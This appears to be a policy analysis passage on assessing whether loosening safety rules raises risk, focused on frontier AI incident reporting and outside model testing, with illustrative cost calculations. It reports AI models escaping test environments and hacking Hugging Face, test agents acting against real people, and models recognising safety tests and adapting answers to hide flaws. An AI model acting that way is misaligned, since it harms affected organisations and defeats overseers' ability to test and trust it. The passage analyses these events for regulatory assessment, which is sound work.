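If ending the inspections causes 20 deaths a year, and the ministry needs two years to be sure of that and another to restore the inspections, "loosen and watch" means accepting about 60 deaths. A government should state that possible toll before it loosens the rule. The calculation assumes that the restored rule applies to everyone again. That won't be true after the EU's delay, because systems already on sale can stay exempt.

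Sometimes the only way to learn whether loosening a rule raises risk is to loosen it. Fisher and Hanemann call this dependent learning. Their example is oil off the California coast, where a company may have to drill to find out whether there is enough to be worth extracting. This strengthens the case for some drilling, but the company can learn from an exploratory well, which is much smaller than an oilfield.

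A pilot can also test whether a rule is needed. In the example with a permanent loss, suppose the government exempts a tenth of the firms for a year and this shows whether the rule was needed. Suppose also that the harm is proportional to the number of exempt firms. If the rule was not needed, the pilot saves 1 and then loosening it for everyone saves 90. If it was needed, the pilot saves 1 and loses 30. The expected value is 0.9 × 91 − 0.1 × 29 = 79, nearly as good as a study that puts nobody at risk. A pilot loses this advantage if a single exempt firm could cause the whole loss.

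### When waiting is a mistake

The OECD guide says that delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the uncertainty. In the example, if a year's study gives no false alarms but may miss a real danger, waiting beats loosening now only if the study has more than a 48 percent chance of detecting that danger. Waiting for a perfect answer is worth 72 if it takes two years, but 63 if it takes three, which is less than loosening at once. Accident statistics on a rare harm would take decades, so a study has to use quicker evidence, such as laboratory tests or near misses. Officials who ask for more time should say what they will learn and by when.

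The case for loosening and watching is weaker because governments may not be able to bring the rule back. Companies that have got used to an exemption will lobby to keep it. If the rule in the last row returned after a year with probability *q*, and otherwise never, loosening now would be worth 70 + 18*q*, which beats the 81 from waiting only if *q* is above 61 percent. Louisiana took five years to restore its helmet law. With a five-year delay, loosening now is worth 80, slightly less than waiting. An expiry date on the exemption makes the rule more likely to return, but legislators can keep extending the exemption, as Congress did with private spaceflight.

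Finally, keeping a rule for another year can itself do permanent damage. The OECD guide makes this point about climate policy. Some people argue for delaying emissions controls until the science improves, to avoid sinking money into measures that prove unnecessary, but warming may do irreversible damage in the meantime. In the example, loosening at once would be better if the extra year under the old rule also did permanent harm worth more than 11. The two deaths a year from the audit rule would exceed that if the figures are in millions of euros and each death is valued at more than €5.5 million.

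The EU faced irreversible losses whether or not it delayed its high-risk duties. Had the duties begun on time, some companies might have had to redo their compliance work once the standards arrived. Under the delay, people whom unchecked hiring filters wrongly reject lose jobs they won't get back. Option value supports postponing the spending, but it equally supports starting the protection on time, so an assessor has to estimate both losses and the chance that the standards will be ready by December 2027.

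## Assessing a change to frontier AI rules

The claim that looser rules do not reduce safety is especially hard to test for frontier AI, because the worst harms the rules guard against have never happened, the companies bound by the rules hold most of the evidence, and new models replace old ones within months. An assessor has to start from what governments and outside testers can see.

### What developers have to report

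The EU, California, New York and Illinois all have laws that make developers report serious incidents. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison from a Washington think tank, shows how they differ:

| Rules | Who reports incidents | Deadline | Outside testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they used it |
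| New York, RAISE Act | The same, if the developer's yearly revenue is at least $500 million | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | As in California |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Developers of the largest models | As in California | Mandatory |
| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers of models above 10²⁵ calculations, or of smaller ones that the AI Office designates | 2 to 15 days | Expected under the Code, with exceptions |

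The Code is a voluntary document that explains how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. Companies that sign it have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. They can skip outside testing if a new model is similar to one already known to be safe enough, or if they can't find suitable testers.

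California's deadline for reporting an incident runs from the day the developer discovers it, according to the statute's text on the legal database Counsel Stack. A developer that doesn't look for incidents therefore has less to report, as with the carmakers in the American crash data.

Individual incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and CalMatters (2025) notes that even lawmakers' copies may leave out what companies call trade secrets. The state's first yearly summary is not due until 1 January 2027, according to its tracker, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. So as of early December 2026, California has published no official count of incidents, and New York has none because its law is not yet in force. The EU's AI Office was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic for their numbers in the autumn.

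California's count of reported incidents could also fall without any loosening. The state's emergency services office may let developers follow a federal reporting duty instead of the state's if the federal duty is at least as strict. Developers would then report to the federal government, and an analyst who looked only at the state's summaries would see fewer incidents even if just as many occurred.

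### The hacks that fell below the threshold

In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that none of these incidents triggered California's law, SB 53, and that the public learned of OpenAI's incident because the company chose to disclose it. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the hack did not meet the reporting threshold. The likely reason is that the law's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe.

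By 30 September OpenAI had sent notices to 100 outside organisations that its models had affected, for example by getting past security controls or possibly disrupting an online service (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). In November, California's attorney general sued the company, arguing that a lack of safeguards had led to the Hugging Face hack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026).

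These are the near misses an assessor needs, but the state's first summary may include none of them. If Congress abolished the states' reporting duties in 2027, the official figures for 2026 and 2028 might both be close to zero, so a before-and-after comparison would show no change.

Two proposals would bring more incidents into the count. On 18 November, California's government published recommendations that include broader incident reporting, mandatory independent testing throughout a model's development, and a power to order emergency shutdowns (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, Governor of California, 2026). OpenAI has asked the state to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, but its proposed definition covers only conduct that could both bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise that organisation's confidential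 information. OpenAI's notices used a looser definition, so some of the 100 cases would probably not qualify.

A wider definition of an incident would make the number of reported incidents jump in the year it took effect, regardless of any change in safety. The emergency services office could prevent confusion by marking, for a few years, which incidents would have counted under the old definition.

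### Developers' risk reports and outside tests

SB 53 requires the largest developers to submit summaries of internal-use risks, by default every three months, according to *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the page for these reports from Cal OES, the state's emergency services office. The summaries are confidential, so only officials can follow how a developer's estimate changes.

Developers publish some material themselves, including the safety frameworks that the law requires, but how fully they keep their promises is disputed. In September 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including for the loss of human control over a model (Forlini, 2026, in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the accusation is right and the state does nothing, enforcement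 has weakened even though the text of the law hasn't changed.

Outside testers can see more evidence, but they can't always publish it. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October 2026. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as aimed at information that could help competitors. METR could still share its broadest conclusions about risk and list the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss. This is better than hiding the gaps, but readers can't check most of the reasoning behind the conclusions.

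Governments test models too. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to evaluate models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, and CSIS notes that a federal order of June 2026 made this access voluntary. That autumn, developers also made a non-binding pledge to the White House to undergo independent audits. Much outside testing of American models is therefore not legally required, which matters a lot when estimating what a repeal would change.

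Voluntary testing can stop even when no one repeals a rule. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that AI agents in one of its own cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests while it tightened internet access and set up live monitoring. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says most testing could resume by 1 October. The pause was sensible, but it temporarily reduced scrutiny of new models.

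### Why this is harder than counting crashes

When a state drops its helmet law, researchers can compare thousands of riders there with riders in dozens of neighbouring states that keep theirs. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers to compare. Suppose a rule binds six companies and the government exempts three by lot. There are 20 ways to pick the three, so even if the exempt companies ended up with the three worst safety records, chance alone would produce that result one time in 20. No outcome of the trial could be stronger evidence that the exemption raised risk.

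The number of models is also small. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked only three models above California's threshold, from two companies, and about fifteen more above the EU's. Epoch estimates these figures, so the true numbers were probably higher, but not high enough for the usual statistical methods.

There is also no unaffected comparison group, because companies sell much the same model everywhere. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to comply with the strictest common standard wherever they operate, and KPMG (2026) thinks the state laws could become a de facto national standard. If a developer has its model tested to satisfy Illinois law, people in Texas use the tested model too. Comparing the two states would therefore show no difference, no matter how many disasters the tests prevented.

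The remaining option is to compare models that had outside tests with models that didn't. But companies may well pay for the most testing on the models that worry them most. Tested models could then have worse records than untested ones even if the tests work, just as people who see a doctor are on average sicker than people who don't.

The harms that these laws define as catastrophic, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, have no past rate to measure a change against. An assessor has to estimate the rate from scenario models or forecasts, which are uncertain.

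Models also increasingly notice when someone is testing them. OpenAI says its newer models can often tell, and AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) explains that a model that does may give the answers its testers want to see. The AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that in 96 percent of cases in a UK government test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

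Suppose this year's models have ten dangerous flaws and testers find six. Next year's models also have ten, but they recognize more of the tests, so testers find only three. The official count of dangerous flaws would halve, and a government that loosened its rules in between could cite it as proof that the change was safe.

### The hazard moves while the rule stands still

METR tracks a measure called the time horizon. This is the length of task, judged by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that it doubles about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software. If that pace continued through a delay of 16 months, as long as the one the EU gave to stand-alone high-risk systems, the time horizon would rise about 22-fold:

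2^(16 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 22

A 22-fold rise in the time horizon does not mean a 22-fold rise in risk. A longer horizon helps attackers, but it also helps developers find faults in their own code, and it has little to do with whether a CV filter is biased. The estimate also depends on how fast the horizon is assumed to grow. If it doubled every six months instead, it would rise about sixfold over the same period.

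Even a much weaker link between time horizon and risk would spoil a simple comparison, though. If risk rose only with the square root of the time horizon, it would still grow nearly fivefold in 16 months with no change in the rules. The effect of a loosening that raised risk by half would be hard to pick out from that much larger increase, so the baseline has to be a forecast of risk under the existing rules.

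When a hazard grows quickly, much of the harm from a delay can come near its end. If the risk from some kind of model doubled every 3.6 months, more than half of the harm from a 16-month delay would fall in the last 3.6 months, and shortening the delay to a year would cut the total harm by more than half. An assessor should therefore ask for monthly estimates of the harm, since an average wouldn't show how much of it comes in the final months.

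*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a centre-right think tank, argues for transparency rules on the grounds that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can keep up. That is reasonable, but transparency rules also become outdated. SB 53, for example, missed the July hacks only seven months after it took effect.

### A worked example: ending mandatory outside testing

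Imagine a country that requires an outside body to test every frontier model before release. Its government proposes to make the tests voluntary and says that safety won't suffer. All the inputs below are illustrative:

- Developers release 6 models a year.
- Each has a 5 percent chance of a dangerous flaw, such as giving real help with a major cyberattack.
- Outside testing catches 60 percent of these flaws, and developers fix every flaw that it catches.
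- A flaw that gets through has a 10 percent chance of causing serious harm.
- Serious harm costs €10 billion.

On average, 0.3 releases a year have a dangerous flaw (6 × 0.05). Under the rule, testing misses 40 percent of them, or 0.12 a year, and a tenth of those lead to serious harm. The expected number of serious events under the rule is therefore 0.012 a year, or about one every 83 years.

What happens without the rule depends on how many developers go on testing.

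| Releases still tested | Serious events a year | Expected harm a year | Added by the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.012 | €120 million | €0 |
| Half | 0.021 | €210 million | €90 million |
| None | 0.03 | €300 million | €180 million |

The calculation reduces to one line:

added harm per year = releases that lose their test × chance of a flaw × share of flaws that testing catches × chance that a missed flaw does serious harm × size of the harm

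Each release that goes untested because of the rule change adds €30 million of expected harm (0.05 × 0.6 × 0.1 × €10 billion). The minister's claim that safety won't suffer therefore depends mainly on nearly every company continuing to test.

That claim could be right, because developers already let governments and outside groups test their models though no law requires it, and they have commercial reasons to avoid a disaster. But the zero in the first row is correct only if voluntary tests are also as good as compulsory ones. If every company kept testing but chose quicker or friendlier testers who caught 40 percent of flaws instead of 60, the change would still add €60 million a year.

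The companies that stop testing may also be the ones most likely to release flawed models. The second row assumes that the releases that lose their tests are typical. Suppose instead that careful companies make half the releases, each with a 2 percent chance of a flaw, and careless companies make the other half, each with an 8 percent chance. The average is still 5 percent, so the risk under the rule is the same. But if only the careless companies stop testing, the change adds €144 million to the risk instead of €90 million. Anyone using today's voluntary tests to estimate future risk should therefore look closely at which companies aren't taking part.

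| Assumption, with half of releases losing their test | Added harm a year |
|---|---|
| As above | €90 million |
| The careless half stops testing | €144 million |
| Models spot the tests, so testing catches only 30 percent | €45 million |
| A missed flaw has a 1 percent chance of causing serious harm | €9 million |
| Serious harm costs €100 billion | €900 million |

The third row is easy to misread. If models learn to recognise tests, ending the tests raises risk by less, but only because the rule now protects people less. Even with the full rule in place, serious events would rise from 0.012 to 0.021 a year. A government in that position has reason to improve the tests as well as to question their cost.

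Nobody knows the chance of a flaw, the chance that it does harm or the size of the harm to within a factor of three. The true figure would be about €3 million instead of €90 million if all three estimates were three times too high, and about €2.4 billion if all three were three times too low. All three are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction, but reporting only €90 million implies far more precision than the inputs allow.

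### What the rule costs

Suppose an outside test costs €5 million. If testing becomes voluntary and companies skip it for half of their releases, they save €15 million a year and the public bears €90 million of added risk. If they skip it for all of them, the figures are €30 million and €180 million. Both amounts depend on how many tests are skipped, but if the releases are alike, the added risk is always six times the savings. The government can therefore decide whether a typical test is worth having without knowing how many companies would keep testing, though it needs that number to estimate the total savings and added risk.

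The rule's benefits equal its costs if a test costs €30 million per release, but the test itself is probably not the largest cost, because testing can also delay a release. If a new model would add 1 percent to the sales of a company with €50 billion in yearly revenue, a one-month delay costs the company about €42 million. In this example, the cost of delay is the most serious argument for ending the rule. Much of that money is not lost to society, though, because customers spend it with a competitor or on the company's older model. Developers could also avoid part of the delay by giving testers access to the model before training ends. In estimating the cost of delay, an assessor should count only the benefits that users lose while they wait, such as fixes for known faults, and should ask the companies for evidence of how long past tests took.

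### What to count instead of disasters

Waiting to see whether disasters occur would not settle the argument. The full repeal raises the rate of serious events from 0.012 to 0.03 a year, a factor of 2.5, but the chance of ten years without one falls only from 89 to 74 percent. Detecting the increase reliably, by the standards used in the earlier accident example, would take about 380 years, even if the analyst knew the old rate exactly.

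Test coverage is far easier to measure. With six releases a year, an official can check six records after twelve months and count how many models had an outside test. There is no sampling error because every release is counted. If the minister predicted that companies would keep testing and only three of the six models had a test, the prediction was wrong, and this would be clear long before anything went wrong. A government could write a minimum into the rule change, so that the testing duty returns if coverage falls below, say, five releases in six.

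Besides a yes or no, the record should state what the testers looked for, how long they had, and whether they could see the model's internal reasoning or only its answers. A two-day test with limited access to the model shouldn't count the same as a two-month one.

The number of flaws testers find is useful only alongside the number of tests. When a government ends mandatory testing, the total will usually fall because fewer people are looking. In the example, testers find 0.18 dangerous flaws a year under the rule, or about one every five and a half years. If all testing stops, they find none, which looks like an improvement. Regulators should publish flaws per test and include less serious faults, since dangerous ones are too rare to show a trend.

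Regulators can also measure the 60 percent catch rate. They can give two teams the same model and keep their results apart. If the first team finds 20 faults, the second finds 15, and 12 are on both lists, the second team caught 12 of the first team's 20, which suggests that it catches about 60 percent of all faults. This estimate is too high if the teams tend to miss the same faults, for example because the model hides the same behaviour from both. Alternatively, the developer can plant known faults in a copy of the model and count how many the testers find. Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, so this result is better treated as an upper limit.

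Near misses are also evidence, including escapes from test environments, attacks that a company stopped in time, and flaws that users reported after release. OpenAI's 100 notices show that there can be enough of these events to analyse. To assess the effect of testing, analysts need to know from each report whether the model had an outside test before the event. California's yearly summary will omit this because it reports only totals. Publishing it for each event might identify the company, since there are so few companies, but the emergency services office could use the full reports to compare models with and without outside tests, then publish the result.

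*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes producing evidence for later policy as a central aim of SB 53. The law can serve that aim only if the evidence allows comparisons. A yearly total that doesn't separate tested and untested groups can't show whether testing works.

### Recent decisions that could be assessed this way

The closest real match to the example is the decision by California and New York to drop mandatory outside testing from their bills. California's legislators added the requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. New York removed its version from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition. Neither requirement took effect, so nobody lost any protection they had under existing law. Compared with the earlier drafts, the loss of protection depends on how many releases go without outside tests.

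Both laws make developers disclose whether they used outside evaluators, so anyone can use the disclosures published since SB 53 took effect in January 2026 to work out what share of releases had an outside test without a duty to have one. If the share is close to 100 percent, the two states gave up little, provided the tests were good. If it is 50 percent, the middle row of the example applies. If the share rises noticeably once developers have to comply with Illinois's law, the duty to test is changing behaviour. Even if it doesn't, the duty may protect people later, when a company under pressure would otherwise stop testing. Developers don't have to disclose what the testers found, so the catch rate remains unknown.

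A federal override of the Illinois law, of the kind Congress has been debating, would instead remove an existing duty. An assessor would need three figures from before the override took effect: how many releases had outside tests, what testers found per test, and how many near misses involved tested models. Nobody publishes the last two. Congress could require developers to report them for the final year of the state rules, or exempt the reporting duties from the override. The EU's Code would still expect outside testing, so the assessor would also need to estimate how many American developers would keep testing to meet it.

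New York's lower fines and later enforcement date matter if they change compliance, which corresponds to coverage in the example. No compliance record exists yet, so the state should start by publishing whether each large developer delivered its safety framework and incident reports on time.

The same method works for a company's own rules, such as OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion under its Preparedness Framework. An outsider would need to know whether OpenAI still tests its models for persuasive power, how the scores have changed since the decision, and how often it has caught people using its models for influence campaigns. If OpenAI still runs the tests and acts on bad results, the change added little risk. If it has stopped, the added risk grows with each new model. OpenAI could disclose whether it still runs the tests and publish the scores without revealing how its models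 work.

The pause at the UK's AI Security Institute is the only case here that may work like an experiment. Companies did not choose the pause, so it wasn't aimed at their safest or most dangerous models. The institute could now run the postponed cyber tests on any model that came out during the gap. Each serious flaw it found would be one that a month or two without testing had let through. The result would be rough because few models came out in that time, but it would replace part of the invented 5 percent with an observation.
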